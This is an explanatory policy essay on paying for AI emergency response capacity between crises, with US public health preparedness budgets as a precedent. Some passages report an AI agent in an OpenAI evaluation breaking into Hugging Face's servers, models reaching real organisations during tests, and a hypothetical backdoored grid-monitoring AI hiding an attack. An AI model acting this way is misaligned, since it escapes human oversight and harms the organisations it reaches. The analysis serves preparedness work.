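# Paying for AI emergency response capacity between crises

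## What does it mean to be ready for an AI emergency?

An AI emergency is a fast-moving event that an AI system causes or worsens and that the system's developer or user cannot contain with ordinary procedures. Most AI failures are not emergencies, because the firm concerned can repair the damage itself, as when a chatbot gives bad advice or a coding agent deletes a company's files. In an emergency, the firm needs outside help from a government agency, a hired team or another company. Such events should be rare, so the people and money kept ready for them will go unused in most years. Public health and disaster agencies have long had to fund capacity that sits idle between crises, and they have often gradually lost it once a crisis passed. AI governance is only beginning to face the same problem.

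### What counts as an emergency

Attacks on infrastructure are the most familiar case. Water, energy and farming businesses control their pumps with programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that are sometimes exposed to the internet. In August 2026 five US agencies (the NSA, CISA, FBI, Department of Energy and EPA) warned that attackers were probing Siemens controllers with AI-generated scripts. Such attacks could damage equipment or cause failures that cascade across connected systems, as Greig reported in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (2026). The attackers had mostly been scouting and testing, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University, and nobody had confirmed a destructive attack. This threat would become an emergency if, say, pumps failed in a dozen cities overnight and the utilities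 could not restart them without help.

Planners use scenarios to prepare for the misuse of AI models in biology. In one scenario, from *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a company trusts its safeguards and releases a powerful model for anyone to download. Within months, somebody finds a cheap way around the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies already in circulation. The model then lowers the skill and resources a person needs to make a biological weapon.

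AI systems have already operated outside their developers' control. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets, found that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its servers and taken many thousands of actions there. When the company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later OpenAI said that its own models had done it during an evaluation, as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios's *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that models reached real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach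 ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Hugging Face's staff, rather than OpenAI, stopped the attack. They removed the intruder and rebuilt the affected machines, which kept the event short of an emergency.

It is still unclear when an incident becomes an emergency. The research institute RAND broadly defines loss of control as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI. RAND's Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. The Institute for Security and Technology, in a *Q&A* (2026), expects loss of control to build gradually before it becomes sudden. If so, the hard decision may be when to declare an emergency, and someone has to be responsible for making it.

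Budgets often blur four activities that surround an emergency: prevention, preparedness, response and relief. In the case of the failing water pumps, prevention means taking controllers off the public internet so that the attack doesn't succeed. Preparedness is what people do beforehand so that a response will work if prevention fails, such as finding engineers who know the equipment and agreeing who leads. Response is the work those engineers do while the pumps are down. Relief is the money and help that go afterwards to the households and businesses that went without water. Studies of public budgets usually use only two categories: preparedness spending, which is made before a disaster to prevent it or reduce its harm, and relief spending, which goes to the people and places a disaster has struck.

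How much each activity can achieve depends on the emergency. For the biology scenario, Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention, because so few options remain once a dangerous model is public. In other emergencies, responders can do more after the alarm is raised, and the resources they already have matter a great deal.

### What responders need before the call

Standing readiness is the capacity that somebody maintains before an emergency begins. For AI, it consists of specialists on call, access to models and computing records, legal authority, communication channels, rehearsed plans, and cash that can move within a day. Surge is the extra staff and money that arrive once an emergency is under way. The argument for paying in quiet years depends on how much of this capacity a surge could supply.

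An employer can obtain some AI emergency response capacity at short notice. Hugging Face worked with outside forensic specialists after its break-in, and anybody with a budget can rent more computers. But an employer cannot quickly hire people who already know the systems and have the trust of the company whose servers they need to enter.

Responders can unexpectedly lose access to the tools they need. Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 recorded attacker events with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator handling attack data from an attacker. The team switched to a downloadable model on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. It advises others to have such a model "vetted and ready before an incident". Hugging Face could improvise because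 it is an AI company with spare machines, but a water utility probably could not. Improvising is even harder with computing records, because a log of who used a cloud provider's machines cannot be bought afterwards if the provider never kept one.

Legal authority is the part of readiness that funding helps least. Chatham House (2026), the London policy institute, studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic, and concluded that crises speed up the use of existing mandates and emergency procedures but "rarely create them from scratch". Regulators could act in 2008 partly because the agencies and laws already existed, which is often not the case for AI. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, reported in September 2025 that the UK government lacked the powers it would need to intervene in an AI crisis, as Whittaker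 summarises in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. Some members of parliament have since backed an amendment that would let ministers shut down datacentres in such a crisis, Computer Weekly reported in *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. A power of this kind costs little to keep on the books, but it is politically difficult to pass, and a legislature has to do so before the crisis.

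A warning also has to reach the right people. Wasil and colleagues describe a junior official who hears of a dangerous capability and does not know whom to tell, or who tells a superior who lacks the background to see the danger. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) lists new laws that require companies to report serious incidents: the EU's AI Act, whose reporting duty has applied since 2 August 2026; California's SB-53, in force since January 2026; and New York's RAISE Act, which follows in January 2027. Each law depends on the reports reaching someone who can work out what happened and act on it.

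According to Mengesha and colleagues, governments and companies in all three of Chatham House's cases built their response networks during the crisis, not before it. So these channels can be improvised, but there may not be enough time to do so in an AI emergency. A banking crisis unfolds over months, while the Hugging Face intruder moved through several internal systems in a weekend.

Emergency plans are easy to write but worth little until people have tried them out, and that practice has to be funded before an emergency begins. Wasil and colleagues want simple flowcharts, the telephone numbers of the right people at AI and cloud companies, and regular drills that expose weak points. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets a similar test for response capacity, with separate criteria for a plan that covers AI, arrangements between agencies, and an exercise with an AI scenario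 held since 2024.

Being ready for an AI emergency includes having money that officials can spend on the first day. Governments do find money in a crisis, but a legislature may need weeks to vote funds, while bills for contractors and computing arrive at once. An official with no fund to draw on and no authority to sign can only wait.

Mengesha and colleagues have tried to test this more systematically. They wrote 28 crisis scenarios in four classes (loss of control, concentration of power, AI in biology, AI in cyberattacks) and asked whether a competent state could field each government capability within the scenario's timescale without specific preparation. For 12 of the 13 capabilities they rated, the answer was mostly no. The result is striking, but it comes from a very small pilot. The full list has 65 capabilities, members of the research team did the rating themselves, and no item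 had more than two raters. Where no state has ever acted, a rating is an informed guess. Mengesha and colleagues treat the numbers as tentative, and readers should too.

The differences between types of crisis are more useful than the score. Existing institutions could field several of the capabilities ad hoc for biological crises and cyberattacks, but mostly could not for loss of control or concentration of power. This gives sceptics of dedicated AI teams a good argument, since cybersecurity agencies, which also have plenty of other work, may already have much of what is needed to respond to an AI-assisted attack on a water system. The case for something new is strongest where no existing institution has the job. The pilot also ranked coordination near the top under most ways of setting priorities. It suggests naming a lead institution for each type of crisis and checking who knows whom,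 both of which are nearly free. The main annual costs are the people and their access.

### When idle capacity is worth its price

The basic test takes one line. Let *c* be the yearly cost of readiness, *p* the chance of an emergency in any year, and *L* the loss that readiness would avert if an emergency came. Readiness is worth paying for when

*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose, for illustration, that a response capability costs $20 million a year, that an emergency has a 5% chance of occurring in any year, and that the responders would avert $1 billion of damage in each emergency. The expected saving is 5% of $1 billion, or $50 million a year, which is two and a half times the cost and a good investment by any ordinary standard. Yet the chance of ten years without an emergency is 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the people who approved the investment will probably spend $200 million over a decade and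 see no emergency. The chance of twenty years without one is about 36%.

The result depends a lot on *p*. The table uses the same illustrative cost of $20 million and a chance that stays constant from year to year.

| Yearly chance of an emergency | Averted loss needed to break even | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20 billion | 99% |
| 1% | $2 billion | 90% |
| 5% | $400 million | 60% |
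| 10% | $200 million | 35% |

A decade without an emergency is weak evidence about which row is correct. Someone who started out giving even odds to 1% and 5% a year should, after those ten years, favor 1% by only about 60 to 40. A budget committee that treats the same ten years as proof of waste is reading far too much into them. When responders do handle an emergency well, the limited damage may make the threat look overstated, which is known as the preparedness paradox.

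Nobody knows *p* for AI. Mengesha and colleagues point out that expert timelines for the technology differ by orders of magnitude, and that the UK's national risk assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below one in 100,000 a year. AI is also changing so fast that assuming a constant yearly chance does little more than simplify the arithmetic. But we can still calculate how high *p* must be for readiness to pay. If readiness costs $20 million and averts a loss of $1 billion, it pays when *p* is above 2%. People who can't agree on a value for *p* may still agree on whether it is above 2%.

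Estimates of *L* need as much scrutiny as estimates of *p*, and advocates of readiness tend to overstate them. *L* is the loss averted, which is smaller than the loss suffered, and it excludes whatever existing services would have averted anyway. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) cites plausible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions, all well below a national catastrophe. A $400 million saving is towards the upper end of that range. Jackson also expects accidents to become normal in a world full of AI agents. Frequent small incidents would keep responders busy and in practice, but most could be handled by a company's own staff or an ordinary security contractor, so they would not justify a separate emergency team.

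Preparing for the wrong emergency averts very little harm, and partial preparation may avert little more. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's plans did not account for people without symptoms spreading the disease, as they did with COVID-19. In the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once, with no substitute for any of them. If this finding holds, cutting a readiness budget by a third could remove nearly all of its value, and a small first grant might achieve almost nothing.

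### Why each would rather the others paid

Even when readiness is clearly worth its cost, there is no guarantee that anyone will pay for it. Readiness is largely a public good, because people who don't help fund it can't be excluded from its benefits. When responders stop a fast-spreading attack, they protect every organisation it would have reached next.

If the illustrative capability's $50 million of yearly benefit is spread evenly over 100 companies, each gains $500,000 a year. If they split the $20 million cost equally, each pays $200,000 and comes out $300,000 ahead. But a company that declines to pay still has a team that is 99% funded, so it keeps nearly all of the protection and saves the fee. Benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. If all 100 companies reason the same way, there is no team and all of them are worse off. No single company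 will fund the team alone either, because it would spend $20 million to gain $500,000.

Competition makes the problem worse among AI developers. Mengesha and colleagues, writing about safety measures in general, argue that a firm with duties to its shareholders cannot bear the costs alone while its rivals avoid them. The damage can also fall on others, as in the Hugging Face break-in, where OpenAI's models did the damage on another company's servers. A developer weighing what readiness is worth to itself will ignore other people's losses unless the law or a contract makes it pay for them. Governments face a similar problem, since a country that helps stop an emergency at its source also protects its neighbours without being paid for it.

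The usual remedy for free riding is to make everyone pay, through taxes or a mandatory levy. But a response team can sell part of the benefit of readiness, because it can refuse calls from companies that have not paid, which gives them a reason to sign up. When the team stops an attack at one client, however, it cannot charge the hundred other companies the attack would have reached.

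## Who would respond today, and who pays them?

If an AI emergency began tomorrow, the first to respond would probably be employees of the company whose model had misbehaved or whose servers were under attack. Governments also employ AI specialists, but mostly to test models before anything goes wrong. Emergency response agencies are older and larger, but have few people who understand AI. Outside companies and governments, there is very little beyond attempts to run a response team on donations, such as Sentinel and ALERT.

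### AI companies

Most of the relevant people work for AI companies. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and their peers employ hundreds of researchers who work directly on safety and security, according to *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a study by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) of how the US government could bring in specialists during a crisis. Outsiders can't easily tell how many of these researchers would be free to help in an emergency, because companies are reluctant to disclose their in-house expertise. The companies pay these researchers and would want to keep them working in-house during a crisis. LawAI expects employers to resist lending staff to the government at such times.

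On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI promised to do somewhat more when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Despite its name, the accord covers AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (2026). Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord continues the administration's policy of letting developers regulate themselves, and that its four points centre on independent audits and internal controls.

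The September document had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December, with SpaceX, which owns xAI, named in xAI's place. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, as Stan reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to convene an independent committee of its board to review compliance.

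These commitments may well prevent some emergencies, and a monitoring team could notice one sooner, but they add little to anyone's ability to respond. An auditor who inspects a company's controls has no duty to be on call afterwards, and the December list does not oblige a company to help an outsider whose systems its model has damaged. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline to finish. Amazon and Microsoft, which run two of the largest cloud businesses, are not among the six, although responders may urgently need a cloud provider's records or its help in switching machines off.

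### US federal agencies

The government's main group of AI specialists works at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. CAISI began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff develop standards and test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

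The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September. A third of that was borrowed from a government fund for modernising technology. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at around $350,000 a year, so the entire budget would pay for about 43 people if CAISI bought no computing.

Nearly everyone involved in setting the budget thinks it should be bigger, but they disagree widely about how much. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte called the bill's funding "insufficient" and proposed five times as much, but withdrew the proposal because he thought nobody could yet know the right amount.

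| Yearly amount for CAISI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $15 million | The same appropriation plus that year's share of the loan |
| $20 million | Obernolte's bill, for each year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $26 million | IFP's estimate for a minimal version of the centre |
| $27 million | The president's budget request for fiscal 2027 |
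| $84 million | IFP's estimate for everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of the centre |
| $100 million | Obernolte's withdrawn amendment |

The bill would authorise spending, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money. Congress had not settled the fiscal 2027 budget by November. The stopgap law funding the government expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director, as Bennet reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

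Obernolte told reporters that the break-in at Hugging Face "underscores the urgency of CAISI's mission", according to FedScoop. But even the $84 million version of CAISI would be mainly a testing and advisory body. IFP's largest item is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards, followed by $13.7 million for running those evaluations and tracking AI progress. CAISI's part in emergency response would be limited to helping write incident-response standards for industry and helping set up a centre through which banks and utilities could warn one another of AI-enabled attacks. Its model testers would be useful in an emergency, but somebody would still have to take them off their normal work and put them under the command of an agency that runs responses.

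For an attack on water pumps, that agency would most likely be the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps utilities, banks and federal offices defend themselves against hackers. GovExec (2025) reported that CISA started in 2018 with about 1,000 employees and had nearly 3,200 within five years. Since early 2025 it has lost roughly a third of its workforce to buyouts and budget cuts, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). That is about a thousand people, if the headcount was still near 3,200 when the cuts began. The president's next budget proposed cutting up to $707 million and as many as 766 more posts. CISA may now be partly reversing the losses, as its acting director has told employees that it plans to hire more than 300 people for critical roles.

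CISA has also lost working relationships, which are harder to rebuild than posts are to refill. It never replaced its chief AI officer, and an industry source told Axios that companies no longer know whom at the agency to share threat intelligence with. The White House and other parts of government have taken over much of the coordination. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, which sits under the Director of National Intelligence, adopted its charter in October. The administration denies that its cyberdefences have weakened, according to the Daily Herald. Some experts doubted how well CISA protected infrastructure before the cuts, so its old headcount is not proof of what it could do.

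The cuts to CISA came while AI was making cyberattacks easier, so the agency is not a textbook case of readiness declining after a threat fades from view. Axios' source and the Daily Herald both trace the cuts partly to President Trump's anger at the agency over its past work on elections and propaganda, and the Daily Herald adds a general drive to shrink the federal payroll. *Federal News Network's AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it (2026)*, a commentary, calls for the government to start rebuilding its expertise now. Anyone who designs protected funding for AI readiness has to plan for political hostility as well as fading interest.

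### Britain, the EU and China

The UK AI Security Institute is also mainly a testing body, but it is much better funded than CAISI for the size of its government. IFP calculates that if the US spent the same share of its total budget on CAISI as the UK spends on its institute, CAISI would get $850 million a year, more than fifty times what it has. The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on evaluations of more than 30 advanced systems. This experience gives British officials a good chance of understanding a dangerous model quickly, but not the emergency powers that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found missing.

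In the EU, the AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose models on behalf of the European Commission. As a regulator, it reads companies' safety documents and receives reports of serious incidents. A member state that needed engineers to clear attackers out of a hospital network would turn to its own cyber agency or to the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, a group of private firms under contract.

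China has gone furthest in writing AI into its general emergency system. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention" (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). In September 2025 a national standards committee issued guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and give procedures for prevention, early warning, response and recovery. Chinese agencies have used the same four phases for natural disasters and epidemics, so officials would not have to invent a chain of command during an AI emergency.

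The guidelines leave much of the cost with the companies, which are supposed to invest in preparing for emergencies, monitor their services and review their own performance afterwards. Zhang and colleagues think that a lot of technical work remains, and that China's current rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems and do much less about catastrophes.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers a wider comparison, grading 24 countries on 22 indicators using public information up to 31 August 2026. A mostly Chinese writing group, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge, published it in November. About 40% of the countries, or roughly ten, had "relatively stable arrangements" for incident response, coordination between agencies, recovery and review. Fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries of risks and holding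 joint exercises. Two-thirds had them for monitoring risk signals, so more governments are set up to detect an AI emergency than to respond to one.

High-income countries did better overall. They make up 13 of the 24 countries in the sample, which leaves out most of the world's poorer states, so the shares for the whole world are probably lower. The method could also err in either direction, because it counts a published plan even if the people named in it have left, and it doesn't count secret exercises. Nobody has yet compared how much these governments spend on AI response.

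### Reporting an incident and responding to one

Legislators have moved faster on reporting than on response. California requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours for safety incidents. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, allows two days when an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

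California's rule obliges an AI developer to report an emergency to the state, but the response depends on whom the state employs, what powers they have and whether they can spend money immediately. Zhang and colleagues are therefore only partly right that the rule enables the state to mount a rapid emergency response. Suppose a developer tells the state at midnight that somebody is using its model to attack hospital networks. An official has to read the message, decide whether it is credible and get the company's logs. The official then needs someone who can interpret the logs, and has to persuade hospitals and cloud providers to act on what that person finds.

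Different parties also pay for the two duties. A developer pays to write a report, which costs it little. Taxpayers would have to pay for the people who receive it, and those people may wait years for a report of a serious incident. A legislature can therefore pass a reporting law without spending much, which probably helps explain why American states have more reporting laws than response teams. A report can also meet its legal deadline but arrive too late to help. Under a 72-hour rule, the first official notice of the Hugging Face break-in could have arrived after the intruder had finished.

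In the World Internet Conference's sample, by contrast, more countries had stable arrangements for response (40%) than for reporting incidents and near misses (about a quarter). At least three or four of them must therefore have some arrangements for response but no dependable way to learn that a response is needed. Their officials may first hear of an AI emergency from the news or from the victims.

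A few years of honest reports, including near misses, would also be the best evidence available of how often AI emergencies happen. A government unsure whether to pay for a response team could sensibly start by collecting reports, as long as it employed a few people to read them.

### Does AI need its own responders?

LawAI describes a fictional emergency that shows what specialists would add. A group of electricity grid operators uses an AI system to watch for cyberattacks. Operators begin to see small, unexplained changes in power flows while the system reports no problems, and they realise it has stopped flagging a type of probe it used to catch. A hostile state has just invaded a US ally. The system may be hiding an attack, but if the operators turn it off, they lose their best view of the grid.

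Grid engineers and ordinary cyber investigators could do much of the work here, such as searching for intruders, checking for malware and keeping the power on. But they would be unlikely to find a hidden behaviour that somebody had planted in the model during training. AI specialists would look for what triggers the behaviour, trace who had built and modified the model, check other infrastructure for the same flaw, and design a way for humans to override the model. Few people dispute that somebody should do this, but there is disagreement over whether a government should employ those specialists all year or call them in when needed.

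LawAI makes the best case for calling in specialists when they are needed instead of keeping them on staff. Keeping hundreds of them on the federal payroll at private-sector salaries would be too expensive, and federal pay ceilings would probably forbid it. Even at IFP's figure of $350,000 each, which assumes government salaries, 200 specialists would cost $70 million a year, nearly five times CAISI's budget. Their expertise would also go out of date quickly. After three years in a government office without an emergency, they would know a lot about models that were no longer used, while the people building the newest ones would be working elsewhere. The government may also hire for one kind of emergency and then face another.

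There is some evidence that improvising works, such as Hugging Face's response to its own break-in and the ratings for cyberattacks and biological crises in the pilot by Mengesha and colleagues. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that could carry out large cyberattacks with little human help. The White House assembled a task force within days, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called in the heads of banks. This shows how quickly senior officials can convene people, but it is a weak test of response because the officials were preparing for attacks and did not have to stop one.

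The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from LawAI, which examined the legal routes by which a US agency could hire outside experts quickly. Even the fast routes usually take three to six months. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. Only citizens can get a clearance, and most people with AI doctorates in the US were born abroad. One route for borrowing staff excludes for-profit companies, where most of the experts work, and another bars outside experts from doing work that regular employees already do. Many of the experts also own shares in AI companies, which could create a conflict of interest, and they may not want to sell them for a few weeks of public service.

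With delays like these, outside experts would arrive far too late to help against a fast-moving attack. But the delays only partly support the case for a permanent AI team, because most of them come from rules that Congress or the agencies could change. They could also clear people in advance and sign contracts before a crisis, without paying anyone a full salary to wait. LawAI's evidence is also specific to the US government, where a hiring freeze adds to the difficulty.

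The need for access to AI models is a better argument for a dedicated team. According to IFP, CISA still did not have Claude Mythos weeks after its release, although other agencies did. An agency's mandate and thousands of staff don't help much if the developer has not given it the model, and staff who have never used a model cannot tell a utility what an attacker could do with it. Getting access takes time, legal agreements and the developer's trust, so somebody has to arrange it before a crisis, but a small team is enough.

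The argument about authority rests largely on an episode that lasted 18 days in June. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) recounts that security researchers at Amazon reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. Within about a day, on 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, use the models. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June.

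People who favour using existing bodies can fairly point out that the government acted in a day, under a 2018 law. Rasser draws nearly the opposite lesson and wants a statutory agency with the expertise to check claims like Amazon's and a range of emergency powers short of a total shutdown. It is unclear whether anyone independent checked Amazon's finding, and Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. Lawyers disagree about whether export law applies when a foreigner uses a model that never leaves American servers, and one of Anthropic's customers sued. Rasser expects critics to object that industry would capture the agency or that politicians would misuse it. He replies that without such an agency, companies' unverified claims already drive decisions.

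His account is good evidence that the government needs people who can check a technical claim overnight, and powers that fit the problem. It is weaker evidence for a new agency, because CAISI already has the kind of staff who could do the checking, and Congress could give new powers to an existing department. The decision he describes was also about a possible danger, and nobody had to contain an attack in progress, which would be a response team's job.

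The July break-in might have been a more useful test, but the public knows little about what the government did. Combs reported in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (2026) that the FBI declined to comment. So neither side can point to an emergency that a dedicated government team ended, or to one that existing agencies failed to end because they had no such team.

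The two sides' positions overlap. LawAI argues for surge, but it also wants a good deal of standing readiness to make surge possible. Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps of experts from companies, universities and non-profits. The government would vet and clear them in advance, train them together and call them up for short stints, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. Such a corps would cost far less than hundreds of permanent posts. It could still fail in an emergency, because a reservist from an AI company might be the person that company most needed, and several agencies might want the same few people.

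The remaining disagreement is mostly about which emergencies to expect. General agencies with a list of cleared specialists should cope with most cyberattacks and disease outbreaks, but if a model escaped its developer's control, spending a few weeks assembling a team could use up most of the time available. A reasonable hedge is to permanently employ a few dozen specialists, who would have access to the leading models and practice regularly with the cyber and health agencies, and to arrange in advance to borrow the rest. At IFP's cost per employee, 40 specialists would cost $14 million a year, excluding computing and exercises.

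Small teams are easy to lose, however. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, hired about 50 people for an AI Corps. By the time LawAI published its study in November 2025, some had resigned or accepted the Trump administration's offer to leave.

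## How far have public health preparedness budgets fallen after crises?

The United States has funded readiness for health emergencies every year since 2002, so its budgets show over a long period what happens to this funding as a crisis recedes. In the autumn of 2001, soon after the attacks of 11 September, anthrax sent through the post killed several people. The next year, according to *Public Health Emergency Preparedness After COVID‐19*, Congress passed the Bioterrorism Act by nearly unanimous votes. Since then, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, has given states, territories and a few large cities a yearly grant called Public Health Emergency Preparedness, which pays for laboratory testing, disease tracking, planning and the staff who manage a response.

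The American public health preparedness grant fell from $940 million in fiscal 2002 to $735 million in fiscal 2026, which buys less than half as much. This history only loosely fits what critics of health budgets call a panic-neglect cycle, in which money rushes in during a crisis and is cut once attention fades. Inflation caused a good part of the decline, which took two decades, and Congress never ended the programme.

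### The regular grants

The grant's largest cuts came first, and by fiscal 2016 it had dropped to $651 million, 31% below its starting level, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. It then rose to $735 million by fiscal 2024, and Congress has kept it there since.

These figures leave out inflation. The US consumer price index averaged 179.9 in 2002, 240.0 in 2016 and 313.7 in 2024. To express an old grant in 2024 dollars, multiply it by the 2024 index and divide by the index for its own year. For the first grant, that gives

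$940 million × 313.7 / 179.9 = $1,639 million.

| Fiscal year | Grant at the time | In 2024 dollars | Change since 2002 after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | $940 million | $1,639 million | |
| 2016 | $651 million | $851 million | −48% |
| 2024 | $735 million | $735 million | −55% |

Fiscal years begin in October, so matching them to calendar-year prices introduces an error, but it is far too small to matter here. KFF Health News' *Public Health Experts Worry About Boom-Bust Cycle of Support* reports that the advocacy group Trust for America's Health made its own inflation adjustment and found a drop of about half between fiscal 2003 and 2021.

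Congress added $84 million to the grant between 2016 and 2024, but the grant still lost 14% of its buying power. Its baseline budget, the regular yearly funding without emergency additions, was worth less in 2024 than it had been four years before COVID-19, even though the pandemic killed more than a million Americans. An AI response team on a fixed budget would also lose buying power to inflation. At 2.5% a year, the loss would reach 22% in ten years, even if nobody voted to cut the budget.

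Health departments also receive less than Congress provides. In fiscal 2024, states and other recipients got $654 million of the $735 million Congress provided, according to *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit.

A second grant, for hospitals, has fared worse. It pays for groups of hospitals, ambulance services and public health agencies to plan together and rehearse for mass casualties. It peaked at $515 million in fiscal 2003 or 2004 (published histories disagree about the year) and had fallen to $255 million by 2016. At $307 million in fiscal 2026, it is worth nearly two-thirds less than at its peak, after inflation.

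Congress protected funding for supplies better than funding for people. Federal funding to develop and stockpile drugs and vaccines stayed relatively stable from the early 2000s to 2017, while the two grants shrank. In fiscal 2026 the three main programmes for these supplies received about $2.9 billion, nearly three times as much as the two grants together. Suppliers have an interest in defending their stockpile contracts, and a stockpile's contents are easy to count. AI emergency capacity also depends mostly on people, so the grants for states and hospitals are probably a better guide to its prospects than the stockpile.

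### Emergency supplements

When an outbreak comes, Congress usually votes an emergency supplement, a one-off sum outside the regular budget. Until COVID-19, these supplements gave state and local preparedness much less than the regular grants did. Healio's *Emergency preparedness improves in US following 9/11 terrorist attacks* (2017) reports that Murthy and colleagues counted $12.5 billion in regular grants since 2001 and $1.9 billion, about 15% as much, in supplements for pandemic influenza in 2006, H1N1 influenza in 2009 and 2010, Ebola in 2014 and Zika in 2016.

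The emergency funding for Zika shows why a health department can't simply wait for such money. Zika is a mosquito-borne virus that causes serious birth defects, and it spread through South America in 2016 while members of Congress argued about how much to spend at home. To pay for the first response, the CDC took money from its Ebola work and from the regular funding of state and local health departments. Congress eventually provided $1.1 billion, but by then the mosquito season had ended in much of the country, as KFF Health News reported.

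During COVID-19, Congress gave state and local health departments tens of billions of dollars, many times their regular preparedness budget. The money paid for masks, contact tracers and public information, and later for new laboratories and data systems. In late March 2025, the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would take back about $11.4 billion of the pandemic funds that the CDC administered, enough to fund the regular preparedness grant for more than 15 years at its present level. *Ready or Not* (McKillop, Farberman and Lieberman, 2026) traces the largest part, about $8.9 billion, to a programme that supports disease surveillance and laboratories.

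Several states sued, and court orders blocked the terminations for those states and the District of Columbia. The cases were still open at the end of 2025, so health departments were unsure for most of the year what they could spend. The department has also withheld newer funding. Four states sued in February 2026 over $600 million in grants, some of them for emergency preparedness, according to AVAC (2026), an HIV prevention group.

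There is a reasonable argument for taking the pandemic money back. Congress had approved it for COVID-19, the emergency was over, and states that build permanent systems with temporary money know that the money will end. Mississippi lost $230 million, almost half of its health department's yearly budget. Its health officer, Daniel Edney, said in Trust for America's Health's *Underfunded and Under Strain* (2026) that the department had never counted the money as regular income, so the loss "didn't slam our budget, but it slammed our work".

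Edney objects mostly to the timing. His department was using the pandemic money to modernise its data systems and prepare for the next pandemic, and it had to stop partway. He compares the result to half a house with no walls or roof. Baltimore's health commissioner, Michelle Taylor, told Trust for America's Health that departments would normally have six months to a year to prepare for a cut, and would use that time to train staff for other duties. A planned end to the funding would have saved the government nearly as much and let the states complete their worthwhile projects.

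### What the cuts meant in Columbus

In 2006, the federal preparedness grant paid for more than 20 staff at the health department of Columbus, Ohio. It paid for about 10 by the time COVID-19 arrived, when Mysheika Roberts was the city's health commissioner. Relief money later helped her hire people for the COVID-19 teams. She told KFF Health News that the department needed "funds that we can depend on year after year".

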